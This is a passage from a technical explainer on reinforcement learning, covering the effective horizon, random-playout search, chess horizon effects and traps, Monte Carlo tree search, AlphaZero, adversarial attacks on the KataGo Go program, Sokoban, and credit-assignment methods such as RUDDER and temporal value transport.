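| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 86% |

Always guessing that PPO succeeds would be right 61% of the time, so the first two measures add little. The percentages are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each measure after seeing the results. The correlations cover only problems that PPO solved, but the effective horizon ranked those problems about as well as DQN's training times did, with a correlation of 0.77. Its estimates of the number of steps were typically off by a factor of 31.

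The evidence on reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning, is weaker. The researchers made 77 versions of the MiniGrid levels with extra rewards for moving towards the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. These extra rewards don't change the best policy. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training steps was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues call these predictions accurate, but for PPO they were typically off by a factor of 2.4, while predicting no change would have been off by a factor of only 1.3. For DQN, the measure that ignores later rewards did better, with a correlation of 0.70.

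PPO can also start from a policy that already plays fairly well, and GORP can use that policy instead of random actions to finish its episodes. After a correct first press, a policy that presses the right button 90% of the time opens the 20-step lock in about 14% of attempts. The researchers tested starting policies on 82 problems, training them to imitate recorded human play for Atari and training them on other levels for Procgen. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how starting from these policies changed PPO's training time. They kept the policies somewhat random, because if a policy almost never takes a necessary action, GORP gets almost no evidence of that action's value.

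### Chance events and full-length games

GORP returns to a state by replaying the actions that led there, which is unreliable when outcomes are partly random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) therefore made a second version of each of the 155 problems in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In more than half of the problems, always choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random still achieved a return at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest.

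They also adapted the algorithm into SQIRL, which trains a neural network to predict the return of random play from any state, so it doesn't have to visit the same state repeatedly. SQIRL solved 69 problems, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. This suggests that the three methods succeed for similar reasons, though SQIRL had the advantage that the researchers searched for its best search depth and number of playouts on each problem. They present SQIRL as a way to understand the other algorithms and don't claim it is as practical.

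Nobody can tabulate a full-length Atari game, so the evidence for longer tasks is indirect. Laidlaw and colleagues ran GORP on deterministic versions of seven games with up to 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play. Searching only one step ahead, it scored higher than both PPO and DQN in two games and higher than one of them in three more. In the later study, they tested SQIRL on six full-length games, and it beat both PPO and DQN in three and lost to both in two. These comparisons show that a shallow search with random playouts can compete with standard methods in long games, but they don't show how close any of these methods comes to the best possible play.

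BRIDGE may also contain too few problems with very distant rewards. It excludes any problem in which every sequence of actions earns the same total reward, including those in which no reward is reachable in time. Montezuma's Revenge offered no reward within 10 steps and had too many states at 20, so the researchers made a 15-step version.

The effective horizon also leaves out generalisation from one state to similar ones. In a 15-second version of Pong, the measure predicts about 5 billion steps. GORP took more than 80 million, but PPO and DQN each took fewer than 500,000. According to the researchers, this is because the neural networks learn how to hit the ball and reuse the skill whenever the ball comes back, while GORP has to learn each step of the game separately.

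### Random values in mathematics training

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models learning to solve mathematics problems. The model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time and receives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text, so the choices form a tree, and adding a token has no random effects. He and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the action with the highest average reward when all later actions are random is always optimal. They describe earlier support for the idea as mainly empirical, but the argument for MiniGrid's single-goal levels already covers this case.

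Their algorithm, ROVER, learns these values and usually picks tokens with high values, but sometimes picks others so that the model keeps several routes to a solution. On three sets of competition problems, ROVER raised the share solved on the first attempt by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods, and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts by 16.8 points.

The proof doesn't show how an agent could estimate the values from random play. If only one sequence of 100 tokens were correct, and each token had only ten possible choices, random writing would find it on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. ROVER avoids this search by starting from a pretrained language model and building its value estimates from that model's parameters.

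## Chess: captures that lose the game

Random playouts ranked the actions correctly in most of the benchmark levels. But they are a poor guide when an opponent chooses the replies, because a chess move can work against nearly every reply and still lose to one.

In chess, the only reward comes at the end of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A program that looks only a few moves ahead rarely sees the end, so programmers have long used material as a stand-in. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Captures then earn immediate rewards, even though some of them lose the game.

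### Taking the queen

The Légal trap, named after an 18th-century French player, can arise after these moves:

1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 d6 4.Nc3 Bg4 5.h3 Bh5 6.Nxe5

(N stands for knight, B for bishop, Q for queen and K for king. A move without a letter is a pawn move, x marks a capture, + a check and # checkmate.)

White's knight was shielding the queen from Black's bishop. It has now left to take a pawn, so Black can take the queen. If Black does, White forces mate:

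6...Bxd1 7.Bxf7+ Ke7 8.Nd5#

Black's king move is the only legal one. Black does better to take the knight with 6...Nxe5. After 7.Qxh5 Nxc4, White's queen checks with 8.Qb5+ and then takes the knight on c4, leaving Black one pawn behind.

The table shows Black's material balance as a program would calculate it at each depth of search. A half-move is one move by one player. The program assumes that both sides play for the best material balance within the search, and it recognises checkmate only when the search reaches it.

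| Half-moves searched | Taking the queen | Taking the knight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +2 |
| 2 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | +7 | +2 |
| 4 | Checkmate | −1 |

In a search of one to three half-moves, taking the queen looks five or six points better, because the mate comes on the fourth. Playing out all further captures before counting material doesn't reveal the mate, because the exchanges leave Black five points ahead and the mating move isn't a capture.

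*Similarity Measures based on Local Game Trees* (Evans and Turrini, 2019) includes an even shorter trap: 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e5 3.d5 Bc5 4.Bg5 Ne4 5.Bxd8 Bxf2#. White captures the queen but is checkmated on the next half-move, so searching two half-moves ahead is enough to avoid the capture.

### The horizon effect

A deeper search finds these two mates, but a search of any fixed depth still misses what comes after it. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) named the resulting errors the horizon effect. The horizon here is how far ahead the program searches, not the number of steps over which rewards count. In chess, the final result always counts, even when it lies beyond the program's search.

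The effect can do more than hide a loss. It can make a program throw away material to push the loss out of view. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, describes a position in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program searches three half-moves and then plays out captures. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, gives the moves in modern notation:

- If White retreats the bishop at once with 1.Bb3, Black traps it with 1...c4. The program finds that the bishop is lost.
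- If White first gives up a pawn with 1.e5 dxe5 and then plays 2.Bb3, the search ends there. The move that traps the bishop is not a capture, so the program doesn't examine it and counts the bishop as safe.

The program therefore gives up the pawn. The threat is still there on its next turn, so the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had watched programs continue like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. Friedel shows an endgame in which Black could win easily by letting a rook go, but many programs of the early 1980s gave up four pawns trying to save it and only drew.

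Berliner also described the opposite error, in which a program takes a gain too early. In one position, White can advance a pawn immediately and force Black to give up a knight for it. If White makes two quiet bishop moves first, the pawn can become a queen. A program searching three half-moves takes the knight, because the larger gain lies beyond its search depth.

Some programs of the time searched a promising line two half-moves deeper. This exposed threats that needed one move, but not those that needed two. Berliner estimated that about once a game, a master has to look at least 14 half-moves ahead. The best programs then looked about five half-moves ahead.

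### How common traps are

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, defined such positions precisely. A player is at risk if some available move would give the opponent a forced win within k half-moves. The position after that move is a level-k trap. The Légal trap is a level-3 trap because White needs two moves to win and Black makes one in between.

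An exhaustive minimax search finds a level-k trap by looking k + 1 half-moves ahead, which is four for the Légal trap, as in the table. Minimax gives each position the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is, so one winning reply by the opponent is enough to mark a move as lost.

Ramanujan and colleagues looked for traps at levels 1, 3 and 5 in 200 grandmaster games. After 47 half-moves, about 12% of the positions contained one, meaning that a losing move was available, whether or not the grandmaster played it. In games where a program made a third of its moves at random, the figure reached 15%.

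In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012), the same researchers also counted "soft traps", in which a wrong move gives the opponent a large advantage but not necessarily a forced win. They looked for positions where searches of two and eight half-moves disagreed strongly about the value of the best move, and found at least one in 52% of 50 complete grandmaster games.

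### Why an average hides a refutation

Exhaustive search becomes expensive quickly because a typical chess position has dozens of legal moves. Monte Carlo tree search saves effort by looking further along promising lines. Its best-known version, UCT, repeats three steps:

1. From the current position, follow the moves with the highest scores until reaching a position that is not yet in the search tree.
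2. Estimate the value of that position, either by playing to the end at random or with an evaluation formula.
3. Add the position to the tree and update the average value of every move on the path.

The score of move a in position s is

Q(s, a) + c √(ln n(s) / n(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the average result so far, n(s) and n(s, a) count the visits to the position and the move, and c sets the amount of exploration. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried moves, like the one MBIE-EB used in the river. On the opponent's turns, the search picks the moves that look best for the opponent.

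Suppose the opponent has 40 replies, of which one wins and 39 leave the game even. If the search tries all of them equally often, the average value is −0.025, while the true value is −1. With enough visits, UCT corrects this because it tries the winning reply more and more often.

But the search first has to find the winning reply. After Black takes the queen in the Légal trap, White has 40 legal moves, and only 7.Bxf7+ starts the mate. On the next turn, White has 39 legal moves and has to find 8.Nd5#. A player choosing at random would play both moves about once in 1,560 tries. Until the search has found the mate, 7.Bxf7+ appears to leave White losing, because White has lost a queen.

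Ramanujan and colleagues measured the problem on four chess positions. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so every entry in the last column should be −1.

| Trap | Move UCT prefers | Move minimax prefers | Trap move, as valued by UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

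UCT ranked each trap move below its preferred move. But at level 5, the difference between an acceptable move and a certain loss was 0.01, so a small sampling error could reverse the order.

More visits to the trap didn't solve the problem. The researchers started UCT inside the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT detected the level-3 trap, but still valued the level-5 and level-7 traps above −0.15. In the level-5 trap, nearly 70% of its search went deeper than the forced win it was missing.

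To test whether UCT played poorly only because it estimated positions less accurately than a normal chess program, the researchers gave it the same evaluation formula as their minimax program. Even with 50,000 iterations, UCT played only about as well as minimax looking two half-moves ahead. When both programs used random playouts and no chess knowledge, UCT scored 94% against a minimax search of four half-moves. Sampling is therefore useful when evaluations are poor, but a good evaluation formula didn't remove UCT's weakness in chess.

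UCT had much more success in Go. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to how the games end. A chess game can end suddenly when a king is trapped, whereas a Go player wins by surrounding more territory across the board. It is hard to find a Go position in which one move ends the game at once and another allows dozens more moves.

### When more search makes the choice worse

Averaging can also lose information that the search had at the start. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) studies artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. In a winning position, one move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability called the critical rate.

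The table describes a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, so the wrong move always loses. It shows the share of winning positions after each first move, assuming the program can evaluate every position perfectly.

| Half-moves ahead | After the right move | After the wrong move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
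| 4 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 5 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 points |

Looking one half-move ahead gives the right answer. A program that looks further and averages over all the positions it reaches has more trouble identifying the better move, because both players will have chances to go wrong whichever move comes first. With two moves per position, each further level halves the difference between the moves' average scores. With ten, the difference shrinks tenfold at each level.

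Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT's choices get worse with more search if c is large enough to make it search all moves almost equally. For 100 iterations, their proof requires c to be at least about 330, while 0.4 worked best in the chess experiments. But in their simulations with a critical rate of 1, UCT's choices got worse with more search at every setting of c. At a rate of 0.5, this problem almost disappeared.

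They also estimated critical rates in chess, using the program Stockfish to judge who was winning. The rate was above 0.9 in 40–50% of the positions. This probably overstates the danger, since they counted any disadvantage as a loss and many slightly worse positions are drawn. They leave open whether UCT gets worse with more search in real games. Minimax also got worse with more search in their artificial games at critical rates of 0.7 and above, yet deeper minimax searches have made chess programs stronger for decades.

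### AlphaZero: learning from the final result

AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without any count of material. It started with only the rules and played at random at first. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its training.

A neural network takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. The program then learns by playing against itself:

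1. In each position, run 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. The probabilities direct the search towards likely moves, and v replaces the random playouts.
2. Choose a move in proportion to the number of simulations that tried it. Call these proportions π.
3. At the end of the game, record the result z as −1, 0 or 1 from each player's point of view.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the following error.

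(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the estimated result towards the actual one. The second moves the network's probabilities towards the search proportions, and the third keeps the parameters θ small.

If the network rates a position at 0.2 and the player goes on to lose, which is scored as −1, the squared error is 1.44 and training lowers the estimate. If the network gives a move a probability of 5% but 320 of the search's 800 simulations explore it, training raises the probability towards 40%. The next search starts with this better policy and can go deeper along that line, which gives the network a better training target.

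Every position in a lost game gets the same −1, as in policy-gradient learning, and many of the resulting errors cancel over the 44 million training games. The search also assigns credit more precisely by comparing different moves from the same position.

Once players have lost often enough after taking the queen in the Légal trap, the network's estimated result for that position approaches −1. A search can then reject the capture after one half-move, without working out the mate again.

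### Why self-play helps

A beginner who only plays grandmasters loses every game and can't tell which moves were less bad. The reward of 1 for winning is as sparse as the reward in the six-digit lock. Against an equal opponent, even a player who moves at random wins about as often as it loses.

Ignoring draws, the result of a game with even odds carries one bit of information, while the result of a game the learner loses 99% of the time carries only 0.08 bits. In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so results stay informative without anyone choosing suitable opponents. This advantage shrinks as play improves because more games end in draws.

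Training on results also explains why AlphaZero gives up material. If sacrificing a knight raises the expected result from 0.1 to 0.2, the sacrifice is the better move, and there is no penalty for the lost knight. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program will sacrifice material early for advantages that appear much later. A program that counts material makes such a sacrifice only if its search finds the compensation or its evaluation formula accounts for it.

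AlphaZero still averages evaluations, which should make it vulnerable to traps that minimax would catch. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging helps with a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel. Minimax instead picks out the largest errors. If 40 equally good replies have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate will on average be about 0.22 too low, while the error of the average is typically about 0.016.

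In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, which had won the previous year's computer championship. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72, although it examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. In a longer match in 2018, it won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero remained relatively weak in forced lines. Evans and Turrini recount that during the 2018 world championship, it missed a 30-move winning sequence in one of the games. A supercomputer running Stockfish found it.

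The two approaches have since become more similar. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its evaluation and kept its minimax search. The best chess and Go programs are now far stronger than any human player.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

A program can be stronger than every human and still have wrong value estimates for some positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that also learns by self-play. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

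The attacking program wins by letting KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time and loses all its stones at once. The attack works in over 97% of games when KataGo searches enough to be superhuman, and still in 72% when it examines 10 million positions per move. The attacking program otherwise loses even to amateurs. Human experts have learned the trick and can use it to beat several top programs.

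In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real programs play only a tiny fraction of possible games, and two copies of KataGo playing each other rarely produce these rings. An agent that stays at the bottom of the river has the same problem.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The program then beat the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new opponents against this version and against a version of their own that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence. KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 simulations per move.

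| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricking it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

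The defences helped somewhat, since the new attacks won less often when the program searched more. But a lack of ring positions in training can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs had trained on many of them. They learned to handle particular rings without learning a rule that covered slight variants, which humans find about equally easy to defend against.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The new program reached professional strength, but it lost to ring attacks too. They conclude that self-play is the likely cause, since a program that plays only itself may keep misjudging groups in a way that neither side exploits. They haven't tested this directly.

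### Sokoban: a trap without an opponent

Sokoban is a puzzle for one player, who pushes boxes through a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner can never move again. If the corner isn't a target and there are no spare boxes, a single push into it makes the level unsolvable.

In Sokoban, a reward for each box on a target can be deceptive, like material in chess. Suppose a corridor one square wide has two targets at its closed end, and each box on a target is worth 1. Pushing the first box onto the nearer target earns 1. Pushing it one square further, onto the other target, earns nothing more because the box leaves the first target. But if the player leaves the box on the nearer target and pushes a second box into the corridor, the second box blocks the way to the first. The player can't push both together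 or pull the second one out, so the return stays at 1 instead of 2.

A chess trap works only if the opponent finds the right replies, but a blunder usually leads to a clear loss. An unsolvable Sokoban level is lost whatever the player does next, yet the player can keep walking and pushing other boxes indefinitely. The missing reward looks the same as in a difficult level that is still solvable.

If the only reward is 1 for finishing the level, scoring moves by random play ranks fatal pushes below safe ones, as it does in the single-goal MiniGrid levels but not in chess. But random play may never reach the goal in a level that needs hundreds of correct pushes. There is also no equally weak opponent to make the first successes easy, so someone has to supply simpler levels or the agent has to plan.

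A planning program can use the rules to reject some pushes before making them. A box against an unbroken outer wall can only slide along it, so if there is no target along that wall, the program can reject any push that puts a box there. It can also save the position before a risky push and return to it if the push makes the puzzle unsolvable.

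## A key, some apples and a door: tracing a late reward to its cause

A failed Sokoban level doesn't show which push ruined it. Success can be just as uninformative, because an agent may receive a reward without any sign of which earlier action earned it. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, built a video-game task around this problem. Each episode has three phases:

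1. For 5 seconds, the agent is in a small two-room maze with a key. Picking up the key earns nothing.
2. For 30 seconds, it is in another room, where every apple it collects earns 5 points at once.
3. It then faces a locked door. If it has the key, it can open the door and collect 10 points. Otherwise it gets nothing.

An untrained agent sometimes touches the key by chance and later opens the door, whereas in the river task the agent had never seen the large reward. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) treats exploration and credit assignment as two linked problems, and the key-to-door task mainly tests credit assignment.

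Hung and colleagues trained each type of agent five times. Agents with their method, temporal value transport, learned to fetch the key. The same agent without it didn't learn to do so reliably, and neither did two simpler agents.

### How the apples hide the door

The apple room in the preprint by Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) has 120 squares, each of which holds an apple with a probability of 0.3. An average episode therefore offers 36 apples worth 180 points. The standard deviation of that total is about 25 points, and the door adds only 10.

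Suppose an agent takes the key in 20% of its episodes, opens the door whenever it can and collects every apple. Its average return is 182. If it takes the key and finds 30 apples, its return of 160 is below average, so a policy-gradient update makes taking the key less likely. If it leaves the key and finds 40 apples, its return of 200 is above average, so the update makes leaving the key more likely. Comparing returns with the average removes the usual 180 points from apples, but not the variation in the number of apples between episodes.

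Over many episodes the luck cancels. If n episodes with the key and n without it differ by d points on average, and apple income has standard deviation σ, the difference reaches twice its standard error when

n = 8σ²/d².

For this task, n is about 50. If the reward for opening the door were 5 and the standard deviation were 20, n would be 128, or 256 episodes in total. These episodes are only enough to judge a single yes-or-no choice. The agent chooses among six actions 15 times per second, so it makes 75 choices before the first apple, and most of them have nothing to do with the key.

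Hung and colleagues derive a similar relationship for policy-gradient updates:

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ ‖average update‖² / (apple variance × C + variance without apples)

Here C doesn't depend on the rewards. Once the apples cause most of the noise, doubling the variance of their reward halves the ratio, so the agent needs twice as many episodes to make up for it.

The researchers also tested the effect of variance directly. They made each apple give r points with probability 1/r and nothing otherwise, so changing r changed the variance but not the average. When the variance was low, even a simple agent without a separate memory store learned to fetch the key. Its performance fell as the variance rose. The delay was the same throughout, so the variance caused the drop.

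A lower discount factor would remove most of the noise from the apple rewards, but it would also remove almost all of the door reward. At 0.96, a reward 450 steps away keeps about a hundred-millionth of its weight. At 0.998, it keeps 41%, but most of the noise from the apples remains.

### How slowly the reward travels back

The apples interfere less with one-step temporal-difference learning because each update includes the reward from only one step. But learning is slow, as in the 100-state corridor. If 500 steps separate the key from the door, the door's reward doesn't affect the estimated value of taking the key until the agent has opened the door about 500 times.

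The first change is also tiny. Suppose the agent passes through the same states in every episode and uses a step size of α. After n successful episodes, the estimate k steps before the door has reached some fraction of its final value. That fraction equals the probability of getting at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. If α is 0.1 and the gap is 500 steps, the estimate takes about 5,000 episodes to reach half its final value.

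Researchers disagree about how this delay grows. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) says the number of episodes is proportional to the gap, while *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) says the number of updates grows exponentially. Either can happen, depending on the step size. With a fixed step size, the growth is proportional. If the agent instead averages all its past targets equally, the many early zeros keep the estimate low, and a gap of only 20 steps takes hundreds of millions of episodes.

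An agent can speed this up by storing a successful episode and updating its states in reverse order, which carries the reward back to the start in one pass. But this works only if each state shows whether the agent has the key. In Hung and colleagues' task, the screen goes black when the agent picks up the key, and nothing in the apple room shows whether the agent has it. An agent that estimates future reward from the current image alone gives the same estimate with or without the key, so the updates never link the reward at the door to picking up the key.

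### Multi-step returns and eligibility traces

The oldest remedy is to look further ahead before relying on an estimate. An n-step return adds the next n rewards to the estimated value of the state the agent then reaches. If n covers the whole gap between the key and the door, one episode is enough to credit picking up the key with the door's reward, along with the rewards from every apple in between.

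TD(λ) mixes returns of all lengths. It does this by giving each visited state an eligibility trace, a number that jumps to 1 when the agent visits the state and then shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step. Each new temporal-difference error changes every state's estimate in proportion to that state's trace. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step method, while setting it to 1 makes the agent learn from complete returns.

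The table assumes that the agent takes the key just before the apple room, 450 steps before the door. It also assumes that rewards are not discounted, that the agent already knows the average reward from apples, and that the random variation in that reward is spread evenly over the 450 steps.

| λ | Share of the door's reward that reaches the key in the first episode | Standard deviation of the apple noise |
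|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10⁻²¹ | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.1% | 8.4 |
| 0.999 | 64% | 20 |
| 1 | 100% | 25 |

Choosing λ means trading bias against variance. With a low λ, the agent relies on estimates that don't yet include the door, which makes its error systematic (bias). The error comes mostly from luck (variance) when λ is high. No setting gives a strong signal with little noise, because the trace depends only on time. When the door opens, the last apple gets more credit than the key. Harutyunyan and colleagues call time a reasonable stand-in for cause and effect, but say an agent could do better by learning what was relevant.

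### RUDDER: moving the reward to where the prediction changes

Arjona-Medina and colleagues turn the search for causes into a prediction problem. They train an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward through a sequence, to predict at every step the total return of the episode. The reward for each step is then the change from the previous prediction.

For the agent that takes the key 20% of the time, a perfect prediction starts at 182. It rises to 190 when the agent takes the key, so the agent immediately receives a reward of 8. If the agent leaves the maze without the key, the prediction falls to 180 and the reward is −2. Opening the door doesn't change the prediction, because the network had already predicted it. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward is always zero, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone.

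The predictions are never perfect, so at the end of the episode RUDDER adds any difference between the predicted and actual return. The total then equals the original return, so the best policy stays the same even if some of the reward is assigned to the wrong step.

The network could still learn to recognise a success from the final scene and ignore the key. To discourage this, the researchers feed it the differences between consecutive steps. These differences show when the agent gets the key, but not that it still has the key in later steps.

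In one test of RUDDER, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Moving up and then right loses 50 points at the second step and earns 150 at the end. Any other first two moves earn 50 at the second step and nothing later. The remaining moves are random and don't affect the return. Over 100 trials, RUDDER needed far fewer episodes than temporal-difference methods with traces and several forms of reward shaping, and its advantage grew as the delay got longer. The trace methods all used a λ of 0.9, which leaves about 15% of a trace after 18 steps, so a higher setting might have narrowed the gap.

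The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to PPO made learning faster in 32 games and slower in 20. It raised the final score in 29 games and lowered it in 23. The gains were larger in four games that the researchers picked for their delayed rewards, including Bowling.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs struggle with very long sequences, and they trained theirs on 500-frame stretches of the Atari games. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, still describe this training as unstable and computationally demanding over long episodes. Their alternative estimates a reward for each step by assuming that similar actions in similar situations earn similar rewards. They report faster learning on several simulated robots, but the computation grows with the cube of the episode's length.

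### Carrying value back through memory

Temporal value transport uses the agent's memory to find the cause. At each step, the agent stores a summary of what it sees. When it predicts its future reward, it searches these summaries for useful ones and gives each a weight.

At the door, the most useful memory is whether the agent took the key, since this determines whether the next few seconds are worth 10 points or none. The agent learns to look it up simply to improve its prediction. If the search is strong enough, the method adds an artificial reward to each remembered step t:

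new reward at t = old reward + α × w(t) × V

w(t) is the weight of the memory, V is the value predicted just after the search, and α (not the step size here) is a discount for the jump. With α at 0.9, a weight of 0.5 and a predicted value of 10, the step gains an artificial reward of 4.5 points. Without the key, the predicted value is close to zero, so the artificial reward is too.

The agent can now use a low discount factor to exclude the apple rewards, because the door's value is carried back past them. During the maze phase, the returns the agent learned from had nearly 100 times less variance than the full returns from the same episodes. The method also worked across two gaps, in a task where the agent needed a key to see a coloured square and later had to pick out the same colour.

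But a memory can help with a prediction without being the cause of the reward. If the agent remembers the colour of a wall while standing at the door, its actions near that wall get credit too. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that value transport doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Hung and colleagues call it a heuristic, and found that an agent using it did slightly worse than the same agent without it on a task that needed memory but no long-term credit assignment.

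### Hindsight: how likely was the action, given the outcome?

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome and work out how much more likely it makes a particular earlier action. They compare two probabilities:

h(a | x, y) / π(a | x)

π(a | x) is how often the agent takes action a in state x, and h(a | x, y) is how often it turns out to have taken that action when it later reached state y. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to reaching y. The method multiplies every later reward by this ratio minus 1 and adds up the results to find how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

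The agent takes the key in 20% of its episodes, but in 100% of those in which the door opens, so the ratio is 5. The door then contributes (5 − 1) × 10 = 40 points in one episode out of five, or 8 on average. For leaving the key, the ratio is 0 and the average is −2. RUDDER is designed to produce these same numbers. The agent is equally likely to collect an apple with or without the key, so the apple's ratio is 1 and it contributes 0.

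The ratio also lets the agent learn about actions it didn't take. When the door opens, the agent raises its estimate for taking the key and lowers its estimate for leaving it.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a chain of states in which the first choice decides whether the final reward is good or bad. The states in between look the same after either choice and give random rewards. Averaged over 100 runs, the method performed better under this noise than a standard policy gradient. However, the chains had only a few steps, and the researchers left open whether the method would scale to large neural networks.

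It also helped that the middle states looked the same. If the state includes the key, collecting an apple with the key and collecting one without it lead to different states. The ratio for the apple is then 5 or 0 instead of 1, and the apple noise returns. COCOA (Meulemans and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by estimating what contributed to the reward itself. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains that COCOA replaces the rewarding state with a learned description of the rewarding event. The agent would have collected apples worth 5 points with or without the key, so the key gets no credit for them.

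### Counterfactuals: what would have happened otherwise?

Another way to remove the luck is to compare each return with what the agent would normally have earned in the same circumstances. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this with a baseline that uses information from later in the episode.

Once an episode is over, the number of apples is known, so the agent's return can be compared with the average for that number. With 30 apples, the average is 152, including 2 for the occasional open door. A return of 160 with the key is therefore 8 better than expected, even though it is below the overall average. With 40 apples and no key, a return of 200 is 2 worse than the expected 202. Both updates now make the agent more likely to pick up the key.

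The baseline must leave out anything the action affects. If it included whether the door opened, it would predict 160 in the first case, and the key would get no credit.

Li and colleagues simulate alternative episodes. They replace some of the agent's actions and keep the same chance events for as long as the alternative matches the original. The credit for an action is its average effect on the return across many combinations of replaced actions. They compare this method with both PPO and a basic policy-gradient method, and with eight earlier approaches to credit assignment, including RUDDER, hindsight credit and COCOA.

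One test used a version of the two-button lock that gave a small reward for every wrong press and about twice as much for opening the lock. The researchers gave each run a recording of one successful attempt, so no method had to discover the reward. They ran each method 20 times at each lock length, for up to 10,000 episodes. The performance of all the earlier methods had collapsed by the time the lock reached 15 steps. The new method worked on longer locks, but only when it also replayed the most informative parts of past episodes, and it too got worse on the longest ones.

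It also simulated 16 alternatives for each real episode, and it had no advantage on the lock when those steps were included in the total. An agent that keeps a table of the 15 positions could solve the Bellman equation as soon as it had seen the successful attempt and tried each wrong press once. The failures therefore reflect a weakness in these learning methods rather than an inherent difficulty with 15-step delays.

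In a second test, the agent takes 100 actions. The first leads either to a branch where the reward depends on the last action or to one where it depends on a coin toss. Without added noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one, although hindsight credit failed because both branches end in the same final observation. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, the new method did best. The results suggest that the older methods' successes depended heavily on the task, but they don't overturn the earlier experiments, which used different tasks.

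Recent work still uses simple versions of the key and the door. *Look Back* (2026) trains a model to predict what would have happened after a different choice, and tests it on a sequence with a key, random rewards, a door and a treasure. Over five runs, the model reduced the number of steps the agent needed, though training the model took about 44,000 recorded steps. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a corridor of ten squares, and a language model assigns the credit.

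All of these methods need at least one success to learn from. When Hung and colleagues tried value transport on Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never reaches a reward, the mechanism never triggered.

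## Montezuma's Revenge and Craftax: finding rewards that chance never reaches

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, the player guides an explorer through an underground temple. The first level has 24 rooms, several behind locked doors.

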